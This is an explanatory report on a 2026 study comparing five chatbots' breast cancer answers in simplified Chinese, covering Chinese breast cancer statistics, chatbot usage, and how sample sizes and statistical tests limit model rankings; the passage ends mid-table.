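# Five chatbots compared on breast cancer information in simplified Chinese: the 2026 study and the evidence around it

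## Why people in China ask chatbots about breast cancer

A chatbot is a product that lets people put questions to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce written answers. Many people in China now ask chatbots health questions before or after they see a doctor, and sometimes instead of seeing one. Breast cancer raises many questions because treatment can last for years and involves decisions described in terms that are new to most patients. In a study reported on 10 September 2026, researchers compared five LLMs on breast cancer questions in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China.

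### Breast cancer in China

The newest estimate comes from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. The Global Cancer Observatory's *GLOBOCAN 2024 China* (2026) gives 375,808 new breast cancers in 2024, or 15.2% of all cancers in Chinese women. Lung cancer (472,140 cases) and thyroid cancer (419,502) were more common. Breast cancer killed an estimated 73,030 people that year. A woman's risk of developing it before age 75 is 3.6%, or about one in 28. About 1.17 million people were living with a breast cancer diagnosis from the previous five years.

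The agency's researchers estimated these figures by applying rates from cancer registries that cover parts of the country to the whole population. Sung, Filho, Laversanne and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global cancer statistics 2024* that the validity of such estimates depends on how good, representative and recent the local data are. The number of living patients is even less certain because it starts from ratios observed in the Nordic countries. The overall total agrees with the figure from China's National Cancer Center, which reported almost 5.2 million new cancers of all kinds for 2024, about 2.5 million of them in women, according to Wu (2026) in *New Cancer Cases Rise to Nearly 5.2 Million in China*. For breast cancer alone, the center's figure for 2022 was 357,000, according to Yicai's *Lung Cancer Overtakes Breast Cancer as Most Common Malignant Tumor*. An international estimate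 for 2020 was about 420,000, higher than both the center's figure and the agency's, so the three numbers should not be read as a trend.

In China, 83% of breast cancer patients survive at least five years and 58% of cases are found at an early stage, according to Fan Daiming, president of the China Anti-Cancer Association, in China Daily's *China reports gains in breast cancer detection, survival rates* (2026). Breast cancer is among the diseases for which survival in China trails the United States by a particularly wide margin, according to a review described in Sixth Tone's *China Sees Shift in Cancer Types as Cases Continue to Rise* (2026).

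### What a patient has to understand

Screening means testing women who have no symptoms, usually with mammography (an X-ray of the breast) or ultrasound. If a scan shows something suspicious, a doctor performs a biopsy, removing a piece of tissue with a needle or in a small operation, and a pathologist examines it for cancer cells. The stage describes how far the cancer has spread, from a small tumor in the breast (stage I) to disease in distant organs such as bone or liver (stage IV).

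Much of the treatment then depends on two laboratory results. The first, hormone-receptor status, is whether the cancer cells have receptors for estrogen or progesterone. If they do, hormones probably help the tumor grow, and drugs that block those hormones may slow or stop its growth. The second, HER2 status, is whether the cells have too much HER2, a protein that promotes growth and that certain drugs attack directly. Doctors call a tumor with neither hormone receptor and no excess HER2 "triple-negative".

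Surgeons remove either the tumor with a margin of healthy tissue or the whole breast, and they often take lymph nodes from the armpit to check for spread. Patients may receive drug treatment before surgery, after it or both. It includes chemotherapy, which kills fast-dividing cells; endocrine therapy, which blocks or lowers hormones; and targeted therapy, such as drugs against HER2. Many patients also receive radiotherapy. After treatment, doctors use scheduled follow-up examinations and scans to look for a return of the cancer and for late side effects.

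No one can usefully answer "Which drug should I take?" without knowing the cancer's stage, the receptor results and, for endocrine therapy, whether the woman has gone through menopause. A patient who does not know that these details matter may leave them out of her question.

Patients' concerns go beyond the medical terms. For *Large Language Models as a Consulting Hotline for Patients With Breast Cancer* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a team of surgeons in Chongqing surveyed patients about their main concerns and drew up 15 questions. Some are about stage and surgery. Others are about whether children will inherit the disease, what treatment costs in China, whether a patient can breastfeed or become pregnant, and how to look after an infusion port, the small device under the skin through which nurses give drugs.

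Few consultations leave room for 15 questions. Many hospitals allow around five minutes per patient, says Wang Yue, a professor of medical humanities at Peking University, in *医生被豆包们逼得坐不住了？* (钟, 2026), a China News Service feature on patients who bring chatbot answers to the clinic. The feature also cites a 2018 study in *The Lancet* of nearly 28,000 patients at 136 large Chinese hospitals. Patients' ratings rose with the length of the visit up to about eight minutes and then levelled off, so a five-minute visit is shorter than the length patients rated best. With a chatbot, a patient has no queue behind her and can repeat a question as often as she likes.

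Shen Qi, a professor at Fudan University, surveyed 75 doctors and 143 middle-aged and older residents in 2026. About 70% of the doctors had met patients who looked up health information with AI, and nearly a quarter met such patients more than four times a week. If a doctor and a chatbot disagreed, 43% of the residents would simply follow the doctor, and another 35% would mostly do so but would want to hear why the chatbot's answer was different. The survey was small and did not look separately at people with cancer, but it suggests that many people use a chatbot to prepare for a visit or to make sense of one afterwards.

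### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word (in Chinese, often one or two characters). At each step the program uses the question and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens w₁, w₂, … wₙ to a question q is therefore a product:

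P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, … wₙ₋₁)

During training, developers adjust the model until these probabilities fit a very large body of text, then adjust it further to make answers people prefer more likely. Neither step compares the finished sentence with a guideline or a patient's file. A fluent answer can be wrong because the model learns grammar and a confident tone from nearly every document in the training text, while only a few may contain the correct rule for one drug in one kind of patient. Some chatbots also search the web, which helps when the search finds the right page.

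The answer can also change when the same question is asked again, because chatbots usually choose the next token partly at random. If "letrozole" has a probability of 60% at some point in an answer and "anastrozole", a similar drug, has 30%, the same question can produce either name, and the rest of the answer will follow from it. In January 2024 Liu and colleagues asked Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, each of their questions twice and counted only 40 of 60 responses as repeatable. Current models are much stronger, but they still choose tokens partly at random.

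Zhang Chao, who founded a Chinese medical AI company, argues that a model trained on case records learns to predict the next word, whereas a doctor reading the same record tries to predict the patient's next condition. He gives the example of his grandfather, who developed appendicitis at nearly 100. Medical chatbots replied that the family could choose surgery or not and listed the risks of each, while a specialist who looked at the file said to operate.

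The more familiar complaint is that chatbots are overconfident. *字节的流量逻辑，为何在豆包这里失效了* (2026), an article from 财富中文网, the Chinese edition of *Fortune*, describes a user who asked the chatbot Doubao about an elderly relative's trembling fingers. Doubao replied with a firm, neatly formatted plan for home care and medical visits, and gave no warning. The cause could have been anything from a harmless tremor to Parkinson's disease or a thyroid disorder, and telling them apart takes a physical examination and blood tests. Doubao has since begun adding warnings to answers on medicine, drugs, law and other high-risk subjects.

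### The chatbots and how much people use them

Doubao belongs to ByteDance, which also owns the video app Douyin. Its main Chinese competitors are Qwen (Qianwen in Chinese) from Alibaba, DeepSeek from the company of the same name, Kimi from Moonshot AI, and ERNIE (Wenxin) from the search company Baidu. Studies of chatbots' medical answers also test foreign models, mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, whose makers don't officially offer them in mainland China.

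The research firm QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of stand-alone AI apps in June 2026, up 85.4% in a year, as 杨 (2026) reports in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*. Over the same year, search engines lost users, and the average time per user fell.

User figures for individual chatbots vary by research firm. In the table below, QuestMobile's user numbers come from 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), and its figures on frequency of use come from 李 (2026), *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一*. Xsignal's numbers come from 杜 and 罗 (2026), *AI App月报*. Xsignal reports far more Doubao users than QuestMobile, and part of the reason may be that it counts the website together with the app, as 杜 and 罗 (2026) note in *AI App半年考*.

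| Chatbot | Monthly users, QuestMobile, first half of 2026 (凤凰网科技) | Monthly users, Xsignal, July 2026 (杜 and 罗) | Uses per person per month, QuestMobile, September 2026 (李) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 529 million | 72.0 |
| Qwen | 167 million | 177 million | under 20 |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 139 million | 65.9 |
| Kimi | – | 42 million | 26.2 |
| ERNIE | – | – | under 20 |

How much of this use concerns health is far less certain. The most repeated figure is that Doubao handles over 20 million health consultations a day. Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the rival AI company Baichuan, gave that figure in a public interview, according to *每天2000多万人在豆包上“看病”，大厂们的医疗Chatbots靠什么赢？* (2026), an article by the health-industry consultancy 健闻咨询 on the business news site Yicai. The article does not identify the interview or cite any figure from ByteDance. By the end of August the claim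 was a trending topic, and *AI医生能替你看病吗？* (2026), a video report by the Shenzhen newspaper 深圳特区报, introduced it without a source.

The headlines also changed Wang's claim from 20 million consultations to 20 million people, although one worried person can easily ask ten times in an evening. Such repeat use also weakens the popular comparison with Chinese hospitals, which see about 10 million visits a day. The number itself is believable, since QuestMobile's figures for Doubao imply roughly 900 million uses a day, and 20 million would be about 2% of them.

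Other companies also report heavy use, though these are their own figures. OpenAI has reported 300 million health questions a week to ChatGPT worldwide. Baidu says its health AI services have more than 50 million monthly users, according to 雷达财经's *百度健康 AI 服务月活破 5000 万居行业第一，超15万三甲真人医生为AI回答托底* (2026). ByteDance runs a health chatbot called Xiaohe, and the payments company Ant runs one called Afu. 钛媒体's *AI医疗赛道挤满互联网大厂* describes both alongside several others. None of these figures is specific to breast cancer.

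In late November 2026, the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, warned readers not to treat Doubao as a doctor and called the risks of AI diagnosis extremely high, according to 包头日报's *人民日报提醒别把豆包当医生 AI诊断风险极高* (2026).

### Why the language of the question may matter

Simplified Chinese is a way of writing Chinese that the Chinese government introduced in the 1950s and 1960s by cutting the number of strokes in many characters. Mainland China and Singapore use it, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau keep the traditional forms. Vocabulary also varies by place. The usual word for breast cancer is 乳腺癌 on the mainland and 乳癌 in Taiwan. Someone who types a medical question in simplified characters will most likely see a mainland doctor, buy drugs under mainland names and depend on mainland insurance. A model that does well on an English test can still give this person unhelpful answers.

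Testing a chatbot in English cannot reveal its errors in Chinese medical terms. Tamoxifen, a common endocrine drug, is 他莫昔芬 in standard Chinese. When Liu and colleagues questioned ChatGPT in Chinese, one answer called it 泛素酮, which reads like a compound of "ubiquitin" and "ketone". The same answer gave letrozole as 莱特罗唑 instead of 来曲唑. A pharmacist could probably recognize letrozole from the sound of the wrong name, but would be unlikely to recognize tamoxifen. Another answer called an infusion port 港口, which means a harbor for ships. These errors date from January 2024, and newer models may well avoid them.

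Chinese and American guidelines also differ. The China Anti-Cancer Association publishes its own, while American doctors mostly follow those of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network. Public screening in China relies heavily on ultrasound, for example, while American advice centers on mammography. A chatbot answer that would be scored correct under American guidelines may therefore lead a woman in Henan to ask for a test that her local program does not offer as a first step.

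Advice about cost transfers least well from one country to another. Sixth Tone reports that China has added more than 100 cancer drugs to its national reimbursement list since 2018, and that in 2025 it placed 14 more in a catalog of expensive new medicines that it asks private insurers to cover. Some of those cost up to a million yuan (about $147,000). Whether a patient can afford a drug may depend on which list it is on this year, and neither English text nor old Chinese text will include that information.

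The training text may matter more generally. Liu and colleagues, whose raters scored ChatGPT's English answers above its Chinese ones, point out that its core training data were mostly English and suspect that it in effect translated when it wrote about medicine in Chinese. This is a guess, since they could not observe the model's internal workings. It also may not hold for Doubao, Qwen or DeepSeek, whose makers built them for Chinese users.

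## What "no model was best" means with 120 test items

In the September 2026 study, researchers put 90 knowledge questions, 10 clinical cases and 20 common patient concerns to five LLMs. The models did well on standardized knowledge but differed in experts' ratings of completeness, readability, helpfulness, correctness and safety. They also differed in linguistic complexity, which means features of a text that software can count, such as sentence length. None of the five led on every measure. It is easy to hear this as "they are all about the same, so use whichever you like". That mixes up three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

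- **No model leads on every measure.** Anyone can check this against a study's published scores. A leader that comes second on a single measure is enough to make it true.
- **No model leads overall.** This depends on how much each measure counts when someone adds them up.
- **The differences are too small to detect.** This depends on the size of the gaps and the number of questions.

The September finding is only that no model led on every measure, so one of the five could still be the clear choice for a particular patient.

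### A clear winner that loses on one measure

*Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 on questions about recovery after childbirth. At a hospital in Xi'an, 120 women each asked three related questions in Chinese. Three clinicians then scored each model's set of three answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. ChatGPT scored higher than DeepSeek on correctness (4.75 to 3.35) and safety (4.90 to 3.35), and led by about 1.7 points on both completeness and helpfulness. DeepSeek led only on the clinicians' readability ratings (4.60 to 4.02).

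Neither ChatGPT nor DeepSeek led on every measure, but few women would have had a reason to pick DeepSeek. Someone who cared only about correctness and readability would have to give readability about 71% of the weight before DeepSeek came out ahead. The women found the two equally easy to understand and were more satisfied with ChatGPT (4.30 against 3.00). All 120 women gave DeepSeek exactly 3 for both satisfaction and usefulness. People rarely agree that perfectly, so ChatGPT's lead in satisfaction is easier to believe than the size of that lead.

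Choosing between models is harder when their scores are close. In *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, surgeons rated five models' answers in simplified Chinese to 30 questions about a chest deformity in children. Claude had the highest averages for accuracy (5.39 out of 6) and completeness (5.22), and DeepSeek had the highest for relevance (5.42). Every model averaged above 4.9 on all three measures.

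Different people may also prefer different models. In *Evaluation of Domestic Large Language Models as Educational Tools for Cancer Patients*, 13 patients rated Kimi best of three Chinese chatbots, while six doctors rated DeepSeek best. The groups were too small to show which chatbot patients in general prefer.

### Adding the measures together

A reader can get one overall score by weighting the score on each measure and adding the results. For any given set of weights, one model has the highest total unless there is a tie. "No model leads overall" can therefore only mean that reasonable people would choose different weights and get different winners.

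Another part of the postpartum study shows how this happens. Zhao and colleagues wrote 30 questions from medical guidelines and put each to both models three times in Chinese, which gave 90 answers per model. ChatGPT scored 4.00 for correctness and 3.99 for completeness. DeepSeek scored 3.88 and 4.63. Both measures use the same scale from 1 to 5, so the scores can go straight into a sum. If correctness has weight w and completeness has the rest, the totals are:

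ChatGPT: 4.00w + 3.99(1 − w)

DeepSeek: 3.88w + 4.63(1 − w)

ChatGPT leads when 0.12w is greater than 0.64(1 − w), or when w is above 0.64 / 0.76, about 84%. With equal weights DeepSeek leads, 4.255 to 3.995. These totals are an illustration, since Zhao and colleagues did not combine their measures this way.

The calculation also assumes that extra completeness can make up for lost correctness. The published average and spread imply that DeepSeek's shortfall came from 11 of its 90 answers, which scored 3 while the rest scored 4. If one of those 11 gave a dangerous drug dose, a thorough account of everything else would not make it acceptable. A reader who agrees should first set a minimum for correctness, then compare the other measures only among models that meet it. Here the minimum would be based on unreliable scores, because the three clinicians agreed poorly on correctness.

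Scores are harder to add when they use different scales, as expert ratings and measures of linguistic complexity often do. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* tested six models in Chinese. The typical quality rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 for every model, while a software measure of difficulty ranged from 69 to 112. If these scores were simply added, the ranking would depend mostly on difficulty, and harder text would rank higher. The usual solution is to convert every measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and reverse those on which a high number is bad. Researchers still have to choose what counts as 0 and 1. If the worst model always gets 0 and the best always gets 1, a trivial gap on one measure counts as much as a huge gap on another.

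### What 90, 10 and 20 items can detect

The 120 items fall into three sets that are scored separately, with 90 questions on medical knowledge, 10 on clinical cases and 20 on patient concerns. The numbers below illustrate what sets of those sizes can show and are not results from the September study.

Suppose a model answers 85 of 90 knowledge questions correctly, or 94.4%. Another 90 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. Here it is about 2.4 percentage points. The simplest 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, but it is unreliable for scores near 100%. Wilson's method, which corrects for this, gives an interval of roughly 88% to 98%. Halving its width would take about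 four times as many questions.

The uncertainty is much greater with 10 cases. If the experts mark each case right or wrong, a model that gets 8 right has an interval from 49% to 94%.

Safety is the hardest to establish because the errors that matter most may be rare. Suppose a model gives no unsafe answer to 20 patient concerns. If its true rate of unsafe answers were p, the chance of 20 safe answers in a row would be (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. So 20 safe answers are still compatible with a true rate of about one unsafe answer in seven. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 safe answers in a row.

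All these intervals are calculated as if the questions were a random draw from everything patients might ask. Researchers usually choose questions to cover a list of topics, and the intervals don't reflect any bias in that choice.

Asking the same question several times adds less information than asking new ones. In the guideline part of the postpartum study, Zhao and colleagues analyzed 90 answers per model as separate observations, although they came from only 30 questions. If a model gives equally good answers each time, the sample is effectively 30, and the confidence interval should be about 1.7 times as wide. For the women's own questions, the team avoided this problem by scoring each woman's three answers as one set. They acknowledge that, with this method, two good answers can hide a serious omission in the third.

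### Comparing models on the same questions

Comparing two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap wastes information when both answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, which affects both scores in the same way. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by using only the questions on which the models differ.

If one model answers 85 of 90 questions correctly and another answers 79, their intervals, 88% to 98% and 79% to 93%, overlap considerably. Suppose the weaker model missed the five questions the stronger one missed, plus six more. The stronger model was then right on all six questions where they differed. If the models were equally good, a split this lopsided would be as likely as six coin tosses all landing on the same side, or about 3%. Researchers usually call a difference "statistically significant" if this probability, called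 the P value, is below 5%.

If the two models instead missed entirely different questions, the disagreements would split 11 to 5 and the P value would rise to 21%. The totals would still be 85 and 79, so a reader couldn't tell these cases apart from the totals alone. The P value comes from McNemar's test, which Cochran's Q extends to three or more models.

Five models make ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests are not independent, because each model appears in four pairs, but the chance of a false positive still grows with every added measure. Five measures make 50 comparisons.

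Researchers therefore demand stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so with ten pairs, each P value must be 0.5% or lower. Holm's method applies the same limit to the smallest P value, then relaxes it for each larger one. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It allows some false findings but limits their expected share among the significant results.

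The choice of correction can determine whether a difference is significant. *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support* (Wu, 2026) compared five models on 33 questions about nursing cancer patients. Only DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed significantly, with a P value of 0.008 that rose to 0.04 after a lenient correction. Bonferroni's or Holm's method would have raised it to 0.08, and no pair would have differed significantly. However, Wu used a test meant for unrelated samples, although all five models had answered the same questions. A paired test might well have found more differences.

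Sometimes a test set is too small for any two models to differ significantly. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, experts judged four models' answers to 25 questions. In Chinese, the number of unsafe answers ranged from 0 to 5 per model. A test of all four models together found a difference (P = 0.04), but no pair differed significantly. No pair could have under the exact form of McNemar's test, because even 5 unsafe answers against 0 gives P = 0.0625.

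The same arithmetic applies to the 20 patient concerns. If experts marked each answer safe or unsafe, and the researchers used Bonferroni's correction for the ten pairs of models, a model with nine unsafe answers would differ significantly from one with none, but a model with eight would not. Ratings on a scale can reveal smaller differences because they also separate good answers from excellent ones.

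### Six chatbots on diabetic kidney disease

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, tested chatbots on kidney damage from diabetes. They chose 42 of 86 candidate questions and asked each chatbot every question once, in English. Five clinicians marked each answer safe or potentially unsafe without knowing which chatbot wrote it, and the majority decided. The clinicians also scored accuracy and empathy from 1 to 5.

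| Chatbot | Safe answers out of 42 | Median accuracy | Median empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39 (92.9%) | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | 38 (90.5%) | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Kimi | 37 (88.1%) | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen | 37 (88.1%) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini | 36 (85.7%) | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Doubao | 35 (83.3%) | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The safety results did not differ significantly (P = 0.73), although Doubao gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as ChatGPT. The accuracy ratings (P < 0.001) and the empathy ratings did differ.

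The accuracy and safety results come from the same 252 answers. A safe-or-unsafe mark gives little information when most answers are safe. ChatGPT had three unsafe answers and Doubao had seven, and the Wilson confidence intervals for the share of safe answers are 81% to 98% for ChatGPT and 69% to 92% for Doubao. The accuracy score is an average of five ratings, so it can register a small advantage on nearly every question. An ordinary unpaired test would need about 180 questions per model, even before any correction, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true safety gap as large as the one between ChatGPT and Doubao. Yu and colleagues chose 42 questions to cover the subject, and they warn that the safety result does not show the chatbots to be equally safe.

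A count of unsafe answers also doesn't measure how bad each one is. The most common fault among the 30 unsafe answers was incomplete information about a drug's use, monitoring or side effects. Doubao gave fixed daily limits on fluids, as low as 600 to 800 ml, without finding out whether the patient had heart failure or was on dialysis. Kimi gave an impossible instruction to confirm a result with "greater than 3 out of 3 tests".

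Judging by the medians and the share of safe answers, ChatGPT equalled or beat every other chatbot on safety, accuracy and four scales of information quality, and only Gemini beat it on empathy. So no weighting of the clinicians' measures could put DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen or Doubao ahead of ChatGPT. A reader choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini on accuracy and empathy alone would pick Gemini only if empathy had more than about 57% of the weight. Including readability could change the ranking, because DeepSeek's English was the easiest to read by all six formulas. The ranking may also differ in Chinese, the language in which most people use Doubao, Kimi and Qwen.

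### How quickly a ranking ages

A ranking applies only to the versions tested, and companies replace those within months. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* tested four models on early breast cancer in August and September 2025. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions*, also about breast cancer, tested its models on 13 August 2025. The table lists their versions alongside those in the kidney study and those available in December 2026.

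| Developer | Breast cancer studies, August–September 2025 | Kidney study, June–July 2026 | Available in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

Yu and colleagues finished their questions on 12 July 2026 and published on 30 October, which is fast for a medical journal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of publication. The September study is older than both that model and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

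Newer models are generally stronger, so an old score probably understates what a current chatbot can do. How the chatbots rank is harder to predict. Companies update their models at different times, and one release may improve accuracy while another makes answers longer or harder to read, so a lead of a few questions could easily disappear.

Version names are not always reliable either. Zhao and colleagues recorded "DeepSeek V3" on the company's website in May and June 2026, although Yu and colleagues date the release of V4 to 24 April. Either the older model was still available or the label was out of date. Wu could not record exact versions because several of the websites did not consistently show them. Some chatbots also switch between models without telling the user. To find out whether a ranking still holds, researchers have to ask the current versions the same questions and have experts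 score the new answers without knowing which model produced them.

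## Tests with known answers and clinical cases

The simplest way to test a chatbot is to ask it questions with agreed answers and count how many it gets right. The 90 knowledge questions in the September study are of this kind. Two teams marking the same responses should reach nearly the same score. Agreement is much less certain when experts rate how helpful or complete a response is.

The writer of a knowledge question includes only the relevant details and makes sure that only one answer is right. A patient may include irrelevant details or omit important ones, and if she leaves out her stage or receptor results, the best reply may be to ask for them. A high score on knowledge questions shows that a model can produce a medical fact when someone asks for it clearly.

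Scores also include lucky guesses. If a model answers a share k of yes-or-no questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest at random, it will score k + (1 − k)/2 on average, so a score of 94% corresponds to 88% answered correctly without guessing. On questions with four options, random guessing alone scores about 25%.

### Why strong models score almost the same

Knowledge tests used to separate models easily. In *Performance of the Artificial Intelligence large language models*, researchers gave chatbots 464 questions from Brazilian entrance exams for surgical training. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 55.4% correctly and Google's Bard 51.1%. Their successors, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 77.6% and 81%, and companies have since replaced those too. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) write in *First, do NOHARM* that LLMs have "saturated" the traditional tests of medical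 knowledge. Models now score so close to the maximum that the tests barely show which is better.

If five models each get about 95% of a 90-question test right, each misses four or five questions, and one ambiguous question or outdated answer in the key can change their ranking. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. A model may also have improved in ways that matter to patients without scoring higher, because it already had nearly all the points.

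### The same questions in Chinese and English

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) hit this ceiling in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*. They took 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections, from a public collection on health misinformation. One bilingual clinician translated them into simplified Chinese, and a second expert translated them back to check the translation. In May 2025 the team typed each question into the public websites of 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen, Doubao, Kimi and ERNIE. Two raters marked the answers.

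The models got 1,548 of 1,650 answers right in Chinese (93.82%) and 1,572 in English (95.27%), a difference of about two questions per model. When the team told the models to answer as a committee of leading experts, both scores fell, and the Chinese score (91.82%) was higher than the English one (91.45%). The scores may have fallen because this prompt also allowed a model to reply that it did not know, which the raters counted as wrong.

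The team reports no significant effect of language (P = 0.99), but this P value applies only to ChatGLM, a chatbot from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The statistical model uses ChatGLM as its reference, so the language term describes that chatbot alone, and the table of results shows identical scores for ChatGLM in both languages. A simple comparison of the overall totals in the two languages gives a P value of about 0.07, although it ignores the fact that all 11 chatbots answered the same questions. The data are consistent with a small English advantage or none, but not with a large one.

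Across the years in the table, ChatGPT got 144 of 150 right in each language. DeepSeek got 144 in Chinese and 140 in English, and Claude got 142 in Chinese and 144 in English. DeepSeek's scores are weak evidence that a model built for Chinese users does better in Chinese, but no chatbot's language gap remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. ChatGPT's equal scores suggest that the weakness Liu and colleagues saw in its Chinese answers in January 2024 had shrunk by 2025, at least for simple facts.

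Yes-or-no accuracy doesn't capture many of the errors a model can make in Chinese. For example, a model can correctly answer "yes" and still get a drug's Chinese name wrong. The questions were also translated from English, and Wu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese speakers might ask different ones.

The raters also scored the wording of the answers. After correction, one chatbot, DeepSeek, showed a clear difference between languages on this measure, with its English answers harder to understand than its Chinese ones.

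### How six chatbots scored below 28%

Chen, Tan and colleagues tested six models on colorectal cancer, and the best scored 27.7%, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbots Score Below 28% on Colorectal Cancer Questions* (2026). That result, published in July 2026, is far below the scores above 90% in other tests. The 137 multiple-choice questions came from China's 2023 guidelines for the disease. The researchers told each model to give only the letter of the correct answer.

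| Model | Correct answers out of 137 |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.9% |

The researchers blame the format. When an LLM writes out an explanation, each step can guide the next. It might first state that the question concerns a short course of radiotherapy, then give the dose for a short course, and only then choose a letter. A model that must print the letter at once has no such steps and is more likely to pick whatever most often appears beside the key words. In one such error described by AJMC, the models chose the dose for long-course radiotherapy, which is more common in medical texts, although the question specified the short course. Chen and colleagues call this "keyword matching" in their conclusion, which is quoted by epocrates, a medical reference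 service.

That explanation is plausible, but the effect is too small to account for the result. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning raised medical accuracy by 15 to 20%. Even if those are percentage points, Kimi would have reached only about 48%. Many current models also reason in hidden text before they answer, and an instruction to print one letter does not necessarily prevent this.

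The low scores may have another cause. If each question had four options and one correct letter, guessing would give about 25%, and four of the six models did clearly worse than that. Ignorance alone doesn't produce scores below chance, but tempting wrong options can, and the radiotherapy question seems to have had one. Questions that require several letters, or mistakes in the answer key, can also have this effect. The models also missed easy questions as often as hard ones. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were not reasoning, but it could equally mean that many answers depended on the question format rather than the models' knowledge.

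GPT-3.5, a much older model, did far better on the same disease. In *Evaluating AI in medicine* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2024), it earned a mean accuracy score of 0.91 on 131 questions about colorectal cancer, according to the review *Emerging applications of NLP and large language models in gastroenterology and hepatology*. The questions were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but it is very unlikely that LLMs lost most of their knowledge of colorectal cancer between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1. Putting the same 137 questions to the same six models, with reasoning allowed, would show how much the letter-only rule lowered their scores.

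AJMC also reports that the six models did not differ significantly, but a standard chi-square test on the percentages gives a P value of about 0.004. Kimi and Claude probably did better than the others.

Few patients would ask a chatbot to reply with a single letter, but patients do ask for short answers, and the result is a reason to let the chatbot explain its answer.

### Breast cancer guidelines

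For breast cancer, researchers can take the right answers from a guideline. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support* (2026), a team based mainly in southern China wrote 50 yes-or-no questions. Twenty-four were about images and followed BI-RADS, the American system for grading how suspicious a breast finding looks. The other 26 were about diagnosis and treatment and followed the 2024 American guidelines. One question was whether an oval, dark lump with blurred edges on ultrasound, standing upright in the tissue, could belong in category 4b, which means a 10 to 50% likelihood of cancer.

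Nine models answered every question three times on 21 August 2024. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, answered once, within 30 minutes and without reference books. Each model and each group of radiologists therefore gave three answers per question and received an accuracy score from 0 to 3. According to the corrected version of the article, ChatGPT-4o scored highest at 2.92, which means about 97% of its answers were correct.

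ChatGPT-4o mini and both Claude models had higher average scores than all three groups of doctors, but the differences were significant only for doctors with five to ten years of experience. On the 26 clinical questions, ChatGPT-4o mini scored a perfect 3.0 but did not differ significantly from any group, so the doctors must also have scored close to the maximum. ChatGLM and ERNIE Bot 3.5 scored below all three groups of doctors, but these differences were not significant either.

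The team also measured "confidence", a misleading name for how often a model gave a plain yes or no without further prompting. Claude 3 Opus did so for 93% of its answers and ERNIE for half. A vague answer may be a fault in a test like this one, but it may be the honest reply to a patient whose scan could belong in either of two categories. Every model was highly consistent, and both Claude models gave the same verdict all three times on every question.

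These results come from models more than two years old, and the test somewhat favors them. Doctors normally look things up and see the images themselves, but these questions described the images in words. Recognizing features such as a lump's blurred edges is a large part of a radiologist's skill. The answer key was also American, so an answer that was correct under Chinese guidelines could have been marked wrong.

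### When the experts disagree

Guidelines are clearest where the evidence is strong, so breast cancer specialists vote on disputed treatments at the St. Gallen conference. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared four models' answers to 81 multiple-choice questions with the votes from March 2025. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question. The researchers told the models to search the literature up to the end of February 2025 and to ignore the conference. An answer counted as agreeing with the panel if it matched the option with the most votes.

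The models matched the panel's most popular choice on 54 to 64% of the questions, with no significant difference between them. On the 66 questions with at least three options, 77 to 89% of their answers matched one of the panel's two most popular choices.

Agreement is easier to judge beside the result of blind guessing, which depends on the number of options:

| Options per question | Answers that matched the panel's first choice | Expected from guessing |
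|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 33.3% |
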